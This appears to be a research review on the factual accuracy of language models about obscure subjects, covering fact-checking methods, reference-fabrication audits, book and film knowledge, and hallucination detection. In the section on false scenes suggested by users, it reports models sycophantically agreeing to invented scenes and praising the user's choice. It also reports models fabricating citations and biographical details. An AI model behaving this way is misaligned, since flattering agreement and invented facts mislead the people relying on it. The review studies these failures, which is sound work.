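| Correct alarms | 45 of 140 (32%) | 360 of 420 (86%) |
| False claims among those passed | 5 of 860 (0.6%) | 40 of 580 (7%) |

When a text has few errors, two thirds of the claims a checker flags are actually true, but when the same checker is used on a text with many errors, most of the claims it flags are false. Descriptions of obscure subjects tend to contain more errors, so both flagged and unflagged claims are more likely to be false. If a reader removed every flagged claim, about one in 14 of the remaining claims would still be false.

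But the checker is unlikely to be right about 90% of the true claims in both cases. If it counts "not found" as false, and the sources leave out 40% of the true details about an obscure novel, it passes at most 60% of the true claims. It then flags at least 240 true claims along with the 360 false ones, so at most 60% of the claims it flags are false. Ninety per cent is also optimistic for current graders, which agreed with people on 84% of such decisions in Giordano and Razniewski's study and 88% in Fan and colleagues' study.

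A checker's errors add up over a longer text. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a common rule for combining verdicts, under which a sentence counts as contradicted if the checker finds any of its claims contradicted, and as inconclusive if it finds any inconclusive. Suppose a sentence contains four true claims and the checker has a 90% chance of being right about each, independently of the others. The chance that it accepts the sentence is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 66%. For a description with 12 true claims, the chance that it flags none of them is 28%. When deciding whether to publish a description, it is therefore better to review the flagged claims one by one than to reject every text that contains one.

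### Checking whether a work exists

A catalogue can show whether someone has published a novel under a given title, but not what happens in the novel. To run this check, a program searches for the title, author and year and measures how closely the best result matches them. It doesn't need to split the description into claims or grade them.

The same method works for academic references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for papers on about a hundred topics in four fields, then searched the databases CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar for all 69,557 resulting references. Each match was scored on its title (up to 60 points), authors (up to 20) and year (up to 20). References with at least 80 points counted as real and all others as fabricated. By this rule, the share of fabricated references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku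 4.5.

Much of this depends on the 80-point threshold. With a threshold of 65, the range is 9.3% to 23.8%, and the figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 falls to 22.8%. To test the thresholds, Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 225 of the references:

| Points | Real, according to the web search |
|---|---|
| 80 or more | 75 of 75 |
| 65 to 79 | 71 of 75 |
| Below 65 | 8 of 75 |

Nearly all the references that scored between 65 and 79 points were real, yet they make up 58% of the references counted as fabricated under the stricter rule. If the shares in this sample hold for every model, the models fabricated between about 8% and 22% of their references. The lower threshold is therefore much more accurate, and the headline range mostly measures how exactly the models reproduced the details of real papers.

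The points system can also reject a real paper for a trivial reason, such as a missing subtitle. It scores a title by dividing the number of words it shares with the real title by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Suppose a model cites Chiang and Lee's paper with the right authors and year but leaves out the subtitle. The short title has 4 of the full title's 15 words, so it gets 16 of 60 points. The authors and year add 40, for a total of 56, and the reference counts as fabricated under either threshold. A reference with the right title and authors but the wrong year scores 80 and passes.

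Gaps in the databases cause further false alarms. Under the strict rule, 50% of references in structural engineering counted as fabricated, compared with 27% in language processing and AI. Naser attributes the difference to training text, since AI papers are mostly free online and engineering papers often are not. That is plausible, but poorer database records for engineering papers would produce the same pattern. The problem is probably worse for books. A library catalogue may lack a self-published novel, list it under a pen name or record only a later edition. A checker that treats a missing entry as proof of invention will therefore reject real books that few people have heard of.

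The audit's headline figures understate fabrication in closed-book recall for other reasons too. When models had to name papers from memory, 74% of the references counted as fabricated for questions about recent work, and 55% for questions about foundational work. Both rates are higher than the overall 42%, apparently because the total also includes replies in which the model chose papers from a supplied list. Naser left out the largest frontier systems, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, but Fan and colleagues found that those also give many wrong references without web search.

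Naser also concludes that models invent references only when someone asks for them, because none of the 3,030 replies in a control group contained any. This is weak evidence, since the models in that group were instructed not to cite papers.

Agreement between models helped to identify real references. The databases contained 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave, but 95.6% of those that three or more gave. This filter would work badly for obscure works, because three models would seldom all name the same little-known paper, even if it exists. The models mostly name famous papers. The median confirmed reference from each model had at least 359 citations, while Naser puts the typical paper in these fields at 50 to 100.

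## Measured accuracy of long descriptions of little-known subjects

When researchers check whole descriptions claim by claim, they nearly always find less support for claims about obscure subjects than for claims about famous ones. The size of the gap is harder to establish because reference sources also cover obscure subjects less fully.

### Biographies of rare and well-known people

Min and colleagues sorted the 183 people in their study by how often each person appeared in a large body of training text. The factual precision of the biographies ChatGPT wrote in early 2023 was 80% for the most frequently mentioned people and 16% for the least mentioned. Perplexity AI's precision was half as high for the least mentioned people as for the most mentioned, even though it could search the web. ChatGPT's scores exclude the 14% of people it declined to describe.

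Newer models do much better on average. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured a precision of 90.5% for GPT-4o's biographies of the same 183 people, at about 500 words each, compared with 58% for ChatGPT in 2023. Part of the improvement comes from a more lenient checking method, which searched the web for any claim that Wikipedia did not support.

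*Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), shows that 3.7% of the claims in biographies of this kind were false for the reasoning version of GPT-5, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4o and 24.2% for o3, a later model than GPT-4o. These newer results are not broken down by rarity, so they do not show whether accuracy on the rarest people has improved as much as the average.

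### Subjects from real conversations

All the people in those tests have Wikipedia pages. For *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) instead took about 7,900 names, ranging from Nigeria to a beer called Lunatic Fridge IPA, from a million real conversations with chatbots. They dropped ambiguous names, collected up to ten web pages for each of the rest, and discarded names with no usable pages. For 52% of the remaining names, the pages included no Wikipedia article.

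They asked 15 models for a paragraph about each name. Factual precision varied by subject area, as these five models show:

| | Share answered | People | Culture | Places | Computing | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 94% | 94% | 93% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 88% | 95% | 94% | 94% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 80% | 93% | 92% | 92% | 89% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91% | 67% | 79% | 86% | 85% | 81% |
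| Mistral 7B | 99% | 59% | 76% | 85% | 86% | 82% |

People were the hardest subject for most models, especially the small ones. Claude 3 Haiku did best on people, but it declined to answer more often than any other model. On the 5,891 names that all five leading models described, GPT-4o had a precision of 95.1% and Claude 3 Haiku 93.7%.

Although 95.1% of GPT-4o's claims were supported, only 40% of its paragraphs had support for every claim. A paragraph contained about 27 claims, so if errors had been spread at random, about 26% of paragraphs would have been fully supported. Errors therefore cluster in some paragraphs, presumably those on subjects the model has less information about.

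Zhao, Goyal and colleagues compared eight models on names with and without a Wikipedia page. All eight wrote fewer fully supported paragraphs about names without a page, and the drop was largest for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Some of this gap may come from the checking, since a claim is easier to confirm against an encyclopedia article. The researchers reviewed a sample of flagged claims by hand and found that 19% to 27%, depending on the model, were not errors.

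### Rivers, disasters and cars in two languages

Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, tested GPT-5 and two small models on 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. They divided each group into head, torso and tail by Wikipedia page views, and asked for descriptions in English and Chinese. A small grader model then compared each claim with the subject's own Wikipedia page. The share of supported claims was:

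| | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English, rivers | 74% | 63% | 50% |
| GPT-5, English, disasters | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| GPT-5, English, cars | 77% | 72% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B, English, rivers | 58% | 42% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B, English, disasters | 72% | 70% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B, English, cars | 53% | 48% | 32% |
| GPT-5, Chinese, rivers | 50% | 39% | 35% |
| GPT-5, Chinese, disasters | 45% | 47% | 39% |
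| GPT-5, Chinese, cars | 45% | 41% | 40% |

The other small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, scored within five points of Llama in English. GPT-5 wrote almost as much about obscure rivers as about famous ones, averaging 27 claims compared with 30. A typical description of an obscure river therefore contained 13 or 14 claims that its Wikipedia page did not support.

Many of those unsupported claims may be true. GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard never reached hurricane strength, and the grader found support for this only after Braslavski and colleagues added Wikipedia pages that link to the storm's page. But extra pages did not raise GPT-5's average much. It rose from 50% to 52% for obscure rivers and fell from 63% to 55% for obscure cars. The fall must come from the checking, because extra evidence cannot make a true claim false. The grader uses only the five paragraphs that best match a claim, and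 a less useful paragraph can displace the one that supports it.

The same problem makes the Chinese scores hard to interpret. Across all tiers, GPT-5 scored 17 points lower in Chinese than in English on rivers, 26 lower on disasters and 25 lower on cars, although the Chinese test included only subjects with a Chinese Wikipedia page. To test the checker, Braslavski and colleagues translated claims and evidence from Min and colleagues' biographies into Chinese. The checker found support for 53.9% of the claims, while human judges had found support for 61.7%. That bias could account for about 8 points of the gap between the languages, and shorter Chinese pages could account for some of the rest. When the researchers added search results to the evidence, GPT-5's score for obscure rivers in Chinese fell from 35% to 15%. GPT-5 may well be less accurate in Chinese, but these scores are weak evidence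 of how large the difference is.

### Whether unsupported claims are false

A checker that separates contradicted claims from those it cannot find gives a very different impression. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5 mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. It started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote about the subjects that its own article linked to, and so on. The researchers checked up to ten claims from each article in a sample. For subjects with a Wikipedia page, the results depended on how many links separated them from Bush:

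| Links from Bush | Subjects with a Wikipedia page | Claims supported | Contradicted | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 92% | 84.6% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 67% | 72.6% | 1.4% | 26.0% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

At six links, the share of supported claims was about as low as for GPT-5's descriptions in the RiDiC tail, but Wikipedia contradicted only 1% of the claims. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that support is low because there is little evidence to check the claims against, not because GPT-5 mini makes more false claims about remote subjects.

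The second part of that conclusion is sound, but the first does not follow, because an invented job for a minor engineer would usually count as "not found" too. At six links, the share of true claims could be from 56% to 99%, even if the grader made no mistakes. The audit also covers only a small part of each article, as articles in a comparable sample average nearly 900 words.

Some of the claims that Wikipedia could not settle were true. *LLMPEDIA*, a guide to the published encyclopedia (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), describes an article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supported four of the article's ten claims and did not settle the other six, but other websites supported five of those six.

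Their results also cast doubt on whether having a Wikipedia page affects accuracy. They took 1,000 random articles, 433 of them on subjects without a page, and checked the claims only against websites other than Wikipedia. These sites supported 57.6% of claims about subjects without a page and 56.5% of claims in the whole sample, which implies about 56% for subjects with one. Having a page therefore made almost no difference when both groups were checked against the same kind of source. This supports the suspicion that the way claims were checked caused part of the gap in *WildHallucinations*.

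But GPT-5 mini chose these subjects, so it had at least some association with each of them, which may not be true of a name that a user supplies. The 57.6% figure also excludes the 28% of subjects without a Wikipedia page for which the researchers found no usable evidence, some of which may not exist. If all the claims about them counted as unsupported, the figure would be about 41%.

### One researcher's biography

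The subject of a biography can often settle claims that no public source covers. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026), a software researcher who describes himself as not widely known, asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the errors himself. The full ranking lists 33 models, 13 of which made no errors, although his summary gives the total as 29.

GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash made no errors. GPT-5.1 made two, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro made four. Grok 4 made nine, including invented awards and an interest in photography, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, made at least ten. GPT-4 gave the subject's birth year as 1978 instead of 1981.

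A test like this can prove that a model invents details about a real person, including private ones that an ordinary audit would mark as "not found", but it cannot give a reliable error rate or ranking. Monperrus asked each model one question about one person. A model that averaged two errors per biography would still write an error-free one about 14% of the time if the errors were independent, so the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 could easily be luck. He also counted errors without dividing by the number of claims, which favours short answers. GPT-5 nano wrote the shortest biography and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b wrote one eight times as long. Researchers also have publication lists and staff pages on the web, so models probably have more information about them than about most people of similar fame.

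### Why longer descriptions are less accurate

Min and colleagues found that precision fell towards the end of a biography for all three systems they tested. They suggested that this was because biographies tend to open with common facts such as nationality and profession, and because an early error may lead to later ones.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested these explanations on GPT-4o. Precision was 94.5% when they asked for 100 words and 90.5% at about 500 words. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the longer biography has five times as many claims but nearly nine times as many unsupported ones. Precision was 97.1% for the first sentence, 92.0% for the second, and 90.8% for everything after the first.

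To test whether early errors lead to later ones, researchers put false details in the first sentence, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and had GPT-4o continue the text. The precision of the rest barely changed, at 91.2%. The amount of preceding text also made little difference. A 200-word section on a person's career was about 92% accurate whether it followed 100 or 400 words on their early life.

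Precision was lower when GPT-4o stayed on one topic for longer. The researchers asked for 400 words on a person's early life and, separately, 400 on their career, and found a precision of 86.0%. When they instead asked for two biographies, each with 200 words on early life and 200 on career, precision was 88.3%. GPT-4o seems to give its most reliable facts about a topic first and then fill the remaining space with less certain ones. If so, longer descriptions should reduce precision more for obscure subjects, because the model has fewer reliable facts about them. The experiment did not test this, because it did not separate obscure people from famous ones.

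### Specific details and vague ones

Language models gave less accurate river lengths when describing obscure rivers than when describing popular ones. Braslavski and colleagues used a program to find the lengths in the English descriptions and compare them with Wikidata. Llama's average error was 7% for the most popular rivers and 63% for obscure ones. Qwen's error rose from 3% to 80%, and GPT-5's from 10% to 17%.

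A single mistake in the reference data can change these averages a lot. Wikidata listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, while Wikipedia listed it as 156. One such record among GPT-5's 420 obscure rivers would add 23 percentage points to its average error if the model gave Wikipedia's figure.

The river test does not compare specific claims with general ones. *C-FAITH* (2025), a set of Chinese questions, comes closer to doing so. Most models had high hallucination rates on its questions meant to draw out wrong names, times and places. But these were separate questions, and there is still little evidence that such details are wrong more often than general claims within a long description.

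There is better evidence that a model can raise its precision by saying less. GPT-5 gave a length that the researchers could compare with Wikidata for 420 of the 719 obscure rivers, and Qwen did so for 507. For the 81 most popular rivers, the numbers were almost equal, at 76 for GPT-5 and 78 for Qwen. GPT-5 probably left out low-confidence lengths, which makes its average error look lower than if it had given a length for every river.

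A model can also be vague without leaving a topic out. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a training method that made models more factual. Two people rated how detailed the trained models' descriptions were, ignoring whether they were true, and found them vaguer than the original models' descriptions. In the RiDiC test, descriptions of obscure rivers and disasters used a smaller range of words than descriptions of famous ones, but there was almost no difference for cars.

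More reasoning does not necessarily improve accuracy. When Saeed and Razniewski gave GPT-5 mini a larger reasoning budget, its precision fell in all four setups, apparently because the model added more speculative detail. The share of supported claims rose from 89.5% to 93.0% when the model first wrote a fact sheet limited to facts it was at least 75% confident of.

### What a reader can infer about one paragraph

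For an obscure subject that has a reasonably full Wikipedia page, sources will probably support between half and two thirds of what a model like GPT-5 writes from memory. The unsupported claims could be mostly true or mostly false. OpenAI reported that 3.7% of claims in biographies were false, which suggests that many of the unsupported claims are true, but those biographies included well-known people. The errors in river lengths show that at least some are false. A reader who knows only that the subject is obscure therefore cannot narrow the share of false claims much further than 1% to 50%.

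None of these audits tested the strongest models of late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 answers hard short questions far more accurately than GPT-5 did, so its descriptions are probably more accurate too, but the short-question results do not show how much more accurate they are on obscure subjects.

The range is even wider for subjects without a substantial Wikipedia page, which are the majority. Wikidata lists about 426,000 rivers, and Braslavski and colleagues chose their rivers from the 4% that have an English article longer than a stub. For the other 96%, the opening sentence of a description is probably still more reliable than the rest, but no audit gives readers good reason to trust a particular date, name or length later in the text.

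## What models know about books and films

About a third of the *Head-to-Tail* questions are about films and books, so they allow a direct comparison between famous titles and obscure ones. Sun and colleagues filled question templates with facts from IMDb and Goodreads. One question is about the profession of Tj Singh, who worked on the film *John Carter*. He does visual effects, but GPT-4 answered "actor". The models could reply "unsure", and in 2023 two of them did as follows:

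| | Accuracy | Error rate | "Unsure" or blank | Wrong out of attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head films | 59.3% | 14.8% | 25.9% | 20% |
| GPT-4, tail films | 10.9% | 14.7% | 74.4% | 57% |
| GPT-4, head books | 22.8% | 24.4% | 52.8% | 52% |
| GPT-4, tail books | 16.9% | 12.0% | 71.1% | 42% |
| Llama 2 70B, head films | 39.2% | 28.2% | 32.6% | 42% |
| Llama 2 70B, tail films | 10.7% | 44.9% | 44.4% | 81% |
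| Llama 2 70B, head books | 15.0% | 52.2% | 32.8% | 78% |
| Llama 2 70B, tail books | 3.1% | 56.9% | 40.0% | 95% |

GPT-4's error rate was about the same for obscure films as for famous ones, because it declined most questions about the obscure ones. When it answered, it was wrong 57% of the time on obscure films and 20% of the time on famous ones. Llama 2 declined less often, and 19 out of 20 of its answers about obscure books were wrong.

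GPT-4 did badly even on the most popular books, and oddly, the answers it gave about tail books were right slightly more often than those about head books. The book questions came from only four templates, compared with 13 for films, so the scores may depend heavily on which details those four covered.

Sun and colleagues also tested a change to the standard prompt, which included two sample questions with answers. When they replaced one sample with a question of the same type as the one they were asking, ChatGPT's accuracy on tail questions across all subjects rose by 5.9 points, but its error rate rose by 9.7 points.

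### Newer models and old Hollywood films

Tests of models newer than GPT-4 and Llama 2 use different questions. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses 61 sound films released by 1963. Each was among the 100 highest-grossing films of its year, and its US copyright has probably lapsed. Seven of the researchers watched the films and wrote 779 questions with four possible answers, such as which object the neighbours in one film use to cope with the heat.

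Given only a film's title and year, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 39.4% of questions about the film correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 40.7% and GPT-5.5 38.8%. Random guessing would score 25%. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 40% means it knows about 20% of the answers. Researchers who watched ten of the films and answered their colleagues' questions scored 82%.

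The models knew more about symbolism and the portrayal of social groups, which critics write about, than about details visible only on screen. Some questions are about camera positions, so 20% probably understates how much the models know about the plots. *His Girl Friday* is still famous, but many hits of the 1940s are not, and an average over all 61 films does not show how the models did on the forgotten ones.

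Models get a film's premise right more easily than its whole story, even when they can read the dialogue. In *CineSubBench*, Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei (2026) gave nine models the complete subtitles of 1,012 films and had a grader model score their writing from 1 to 5. The models scored higher on a premise of 45 to 80 words than on a synopsis of 180 to 300 words, which had to cover the main events and the ending. The gap may be wider when a model works from memory, because listings and reviews repeat a film's premise but often leave out the ending. The test includes only films with age ratings in ten countries and subtitles in six languages, which excludes almost all little-known films.

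### Guessing a missing name

The name-cloze test, which Chang and colleagues devised in 2023, measures whether a model has memorized a book's text. A program picks a short passage that contains exactly one name and hides the name. The model has to supply it without being told the title or author. In "Stay gold, ___, stay gold", for example, the missing name is Ponyboy. People score about zero on such passages because the surrounding words rarely reveal the name. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model was trained on the text, although it may sometimes guess a common name correctly.

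*OWL* (2025) tested language models' recall of literature in several languages. Models scored high on *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men* but near zero on less prominent works.

Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, ran the test on 12,916 books, with up to 100 passages from each. Half of these books have fewer than ten reviews on Goodreads, so the sample covers obscure books much better than most. About 70% of the books with a listed genre are non-fiction. To find out how much it helps a model to have a book's full text in its training data, Jia and Nagaraj used Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books that the programmer Shawn Presser compiled to train language models. Books3 contains 6,349 of the books in their sample.

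Simply comparing books inside and outside Books3 would be misleading, because the ones inside may also be better known. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used the year of publication as a natural experiment. Books from 2013 and 2014 make up almost 14% of the collection, and the numbers drop sharply after 2018. By their estimate, a book from a year that supplies 7% of Books3 is about 46 percentage points more likely to be in it than a book from a year that supplies 1%. Suppose a model's accuracy is 1.06 points higher on books from the first year, and Books3 is the only reason. Inclusion must then add 1.06/0.46, or 2.3 points. Their regression does this calculation for all years at once:

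| | Average accuracy | Effect of inclusion in Books3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | +2.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 11% | +2.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | +1.3 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | +1.1 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | +1.0 point |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | +0.1 points (could be zero) |

The effect was larger for books with few reviews. Jia and Nagaraj suggest that a popular book has many substitutes in the training data, such as summaries and quotations, while the full text of an obscure book may be the only place where its details appear.

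For books with more than 1,000 reviews, the estimated effect of having the text was negative, which Jia and Nagaraj call puzzling. It suggests that publication year also affects accuracy in some other way. For example, popular books from years with few Books3 titles include many classics, which people quote all over the web. Adjusting for the number of reviews and ratings hardly changed the average effect, but this does not fully remove the problem. Jia and Nagaraj also downloaded every book in the sample from Libgen, another pirate library. If developers used Libgen too, models may have seen many of the supposedly excluded books, and the true effect of having the text would be larger than estimated.

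Even so, the low scores suggest that models remember little of the wording of most books whose text they have seen. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found the same with a different method in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They tested 14 models, several of them trained on Books3, on 200 books from that dataset. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book, calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, then moved ten characters along and repeated this to the end of the book. A passage counted as memorized if this probability was at least 0.1%.

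Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, either in whole or in part. The exceptions were famous books, such as *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, and Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of both. It could reproduce almost the whole Harry Potter novel when given its opening words.

These tests measure memory for wording, and a model can know a plot without remembering any sentence of the book. But they give reason to doubt that a model knows a novel just because its text is in the training data. Even if ChatGPT's training data contained all of *The Magpie*, ChatGPT might have retained very little about the dinner party.

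### Plot summaries from memory

Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked six models for detailed plot summaries of 50 famous books, from the *Iliad* to *A Game of Thrones*. The models had no access to the books or the web. Each model then graded all the summaries from 1 to 10 by comparing them with summaries from the study guide SparkNotes.

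Most books averaged between 6 and 7, and *Pride and Prejudice* had the highest average, 7.46. Gemini 2.0's summaries scored highest, averaging 7.9, and those by Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B scored lowest, averaging 5.9. These averages depend a lot on the graders. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o-mini gave 5.4 on average, while Mistral gave 8.8.

A summary with serious inventions can still get a middling score. Llama's summary of *Brave New World* had Lenina marry Henry Foster, sent John to study at a "World State University" and made up the ending. Gemini gave it 5 out of 10, because the scale mostly rewards coverage, and a 5 means that a summary addresses about half of the core elements. Gemini also mistakenly marked Llama wrong for making Bernard Marx an Alpha-Plus, apparently because the SparkNotes summary implied only that he was an Alpha. He is an Alpha-Plus in Huxley's novel.

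Automatic measures of text similarity were even less useful. Coronado-Blázquez used BERTScore, which represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. All six models scored close to 0.9 out of 1, with very little difference between them.

BERTScore averages similarity across words, so a few wrong names barely lower it. If a 500-word summary contains ten wrong names, each with a similarity of 0.7 to the right one, the average falls by 10 × 0.3/500, or 0.006. An invented character who acts like a typical character also barely lowers the score. Coronado-Blázquez found that summaries with nearly identical BERTScores received very different grades, and that the scores and grades had no significant correlation.

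Models usually summarize a book better when they are given its text. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 25 classics from memory and with the full text in the prompt. Each model wrote five summaries of each book from memory and five from the text, and a grader compared every summary in the first group with every summary in the second. The grader scored each of the 25 pairs 1 if the summary from memory was more complete and −1 if the other was, so a book's total could range from −25 to 25.

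On average, summaries written from the full text did better than those written from memory for every combination of writer and grader, and many books scored below −20. However, summaries from memory did better in most setups for *Ulysses*, and in some for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which has nearly half a million words. Gemini's summaries from memory also did better for *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*, but at least some of its full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete.

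These exceptions are weak evidence that memory can be more accurate than reading. The graders had to decide which summary contained events or characters missing from the other without having the book, so an invented character would count in a summary's favour. Fu and colleagues checked some of the summaries of these four books by hand and generally agreed with the graders, but they too mainly judged which summary was better rather than counting false statements.

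### Adaptations that leak into the book

Coronado-Blázquez's prompt told models to summarize the original book, not a film or television version. A small, 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 still appears to have mixed the two for Philip K. Dick's *The Man in the High Castle*. Coronado-Blázquez traces its summary to the Amazon series. But the summary's hero, an amateur scientist called "Franklod Farnsworth" who builds a time machine, is in neither the novel nor the series, so the model seems to have invented at least as much as it took from the series.

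Llama gave this summary 1 out of 10, and its explanation contains a clearer case of the same confusion between Dick's novel and the series. The explanation cites the omission of the film *The Grasshopper Lies Heavy*, which is a book in the novel and was turned into films only in the series.

Summaries of this novel ranged from almost perfect to almost worthless, depending on the model, so the confusion is not inevitable. The risk is probably greater for a little-known novel with a well-known film, because most of the training text that mentions the title would be about the film. A model could then describe the film's ending as the book's. As with namesakes, a reader who checked that ending online would find many pages that seem to confirm it.

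### False scenes that a user suggests

People also misremember plots, and a model may accept the mistake. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,000 highly rated films, each with at least 25,000 IMDb ratings, and on the 1,000 most downloaded novels from the free ebook site Project Gutenberg.

In the first experiment, researchers chatted with a model about a film and then asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference". If the model did not agree that the film had such a scene, they pressed it once more. Screenplays and subtitles suggest that about 11.6% of the films mention Hitler.

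The second experiment, HAUNT, has three steps. A model first writes two true and two false statements about each work. It then labels the same statements true or false without seeing which it had written as which. Finally, a user names the two false events as favourite scenes. For films, the results were:

| | Agreed that there was a Hitler reference, after one question | After two | Accepted its own false scenes |
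|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.8% | 9.2% | very few |
| Grok 4 | 34.1% | 39.3% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 67.9% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 55.7% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 58.5% | 77.3% | 64.6% |

DeepSeek and Gemini often praised the user's choice and explained why the false scene was so powerful. DeepSeek did this for an invented scene in *The Shawshank Redemption* in which Red tries to escape in a laundry truck. The results for novels were similar. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-4o accepted fewer Hitler references than GPT-5 did.

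Claude confirmed Hitler references in fewer films than actually have them, so it must have missed or denied some real ones. Its low figures therefore do not show that its answers were always based on knowledge of the film. A model that rejected every scene a user mentioned would get a perfect score in the second experiment.

GPT-5 accepted far more Hitler references than false scenes of its own. One likely reason is that the false scenes contradict events it knew about, such as Andy Dufresne's successful escape, while a passing mention of Hitler contradicts no specific event. If so, models should be easier to mislead about obscure novels, because they know fewer events that a false scene could contradict. The experiment cannot test this because it includes only popular works.

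It also has no independent record of what happens in each work. When a model calls an event false and later accepts it, its answers are inconsistent, but the event may still occur in the work. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Models' measured accuracy depends heavily on who writes the questions. In the labelling step, the five models agreed with the original labels on 91% to 95% of the statements about films and 89% to 93% of those about novels, excluding replies of "I don't know". These figures are far higher than the 20% that newer models knew in the old-films test, but the models chose the facts themselves in this step and probably picked famous ones. They also agreed with each other less about Bollywood films (0.59) than about Hollywood films (0.76), on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even among popular films, models may know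 less about those that people discuss less in English.

### A test for obscure novels

The two studies of summaries from memory used only famous books, and Fu and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to lesser-known ones. *Cloze Encounters* included obscure books, but it tested models on names in short passages, not on plots. These studies therefore don't establish how much of a model's description of a forgotten novel is invented.

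Researchers would draw 400 novels at random from a national library's catalogue, so that the sample could include books with no page on Wikipedia or Goodreads. They would sort the novels into four groups of 100 by how many documents in the OLMo models' public training text mention them. They would also record whether that text contains each novel in full, to separate the effect of the book itself from the effect of what people wrote about it. They would then add 50 novels whose film versions end differently.

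The reference source would be the novel itself, because a reader with the whole book can settle nearly all claims about its plot. A checker who relies on reviews has to leave many of them unsettled, as in the scoring of the imaginary *Lamps of Kerrow*. Two people would read each novel and list its 20 most important events and characters before seeing any model's description.

The score would have three parts: the share of specific claims that are false, the share of the 20 listed items the description covers, and how often the model declines. Readers would count vague claims separately. They could also use the error types in *CineSubBench*'s grading instructions, which include invented events, wrong relationships and wrong endings.

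A hundred novels per group should be enough to detect large differences. If the share of false claims varies between novels with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a group's average has a standard error of 25/√100, or 2.5 points, and a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. If a model declined to describe 75 of the 100 novels, the margin would grow to about 10 points.

Reading would take the most time. At eight hours per novel, having two people read each of the 400 would take 6,400 hours. A grader model with the full text could replace one reader if people first checked its verdicts on a few dozen of the books. Starting with films would be faster, since having two people watch each of 400 two-hour films would take 1,600 hours.

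## Detecting invented details without a reference source

Many obscure books, people and places have no page or review to check a description against. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect invented details without one. They compare several of a model's answers to the same question, measure its confidence, or examine its internal activity as it writes.

Most of these methods give each answer a warning score. Researchers usually evaluate these scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

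### Comparing repeated answers

Chatbots usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A model's answers about who wrote a novel should mostly agree if it has learned the name and vary if it is inventing one.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used this idea to check longer texts. The version that worked best has four steps:

1. The model writes a description using its most probable words.
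2. It writes 20 more descriptions from the same prompt, with more randomness.
3. A language model takes each sentence of the first description and judges whether each of the other 20 supports it.
4. The sentence's warning score is the share of the 20 that do not support it.

Suppose the first description of the imaginary *Lamps of Kerrow* calls the heroine Margaret, and only two of the other 20 descriptions support this. The sentence that names her then gets a score of 0.9.

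Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences, so flagging sentences at random would be right 73% of the time. SelfCheckGPT's flags were right 93% of the time, averaged over all possible thresholds. When the task was to find entirely false sentences in passages that were partly true, its average precision was 53%, against 30% for random flagging. Comparing sentences with the opening of the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the 20 samples raised this to 65%. The researchers used only subjects with long Wikipedia articles, to avoid very obscure ones, so the test leaves out the subjects for which the method is most needed.

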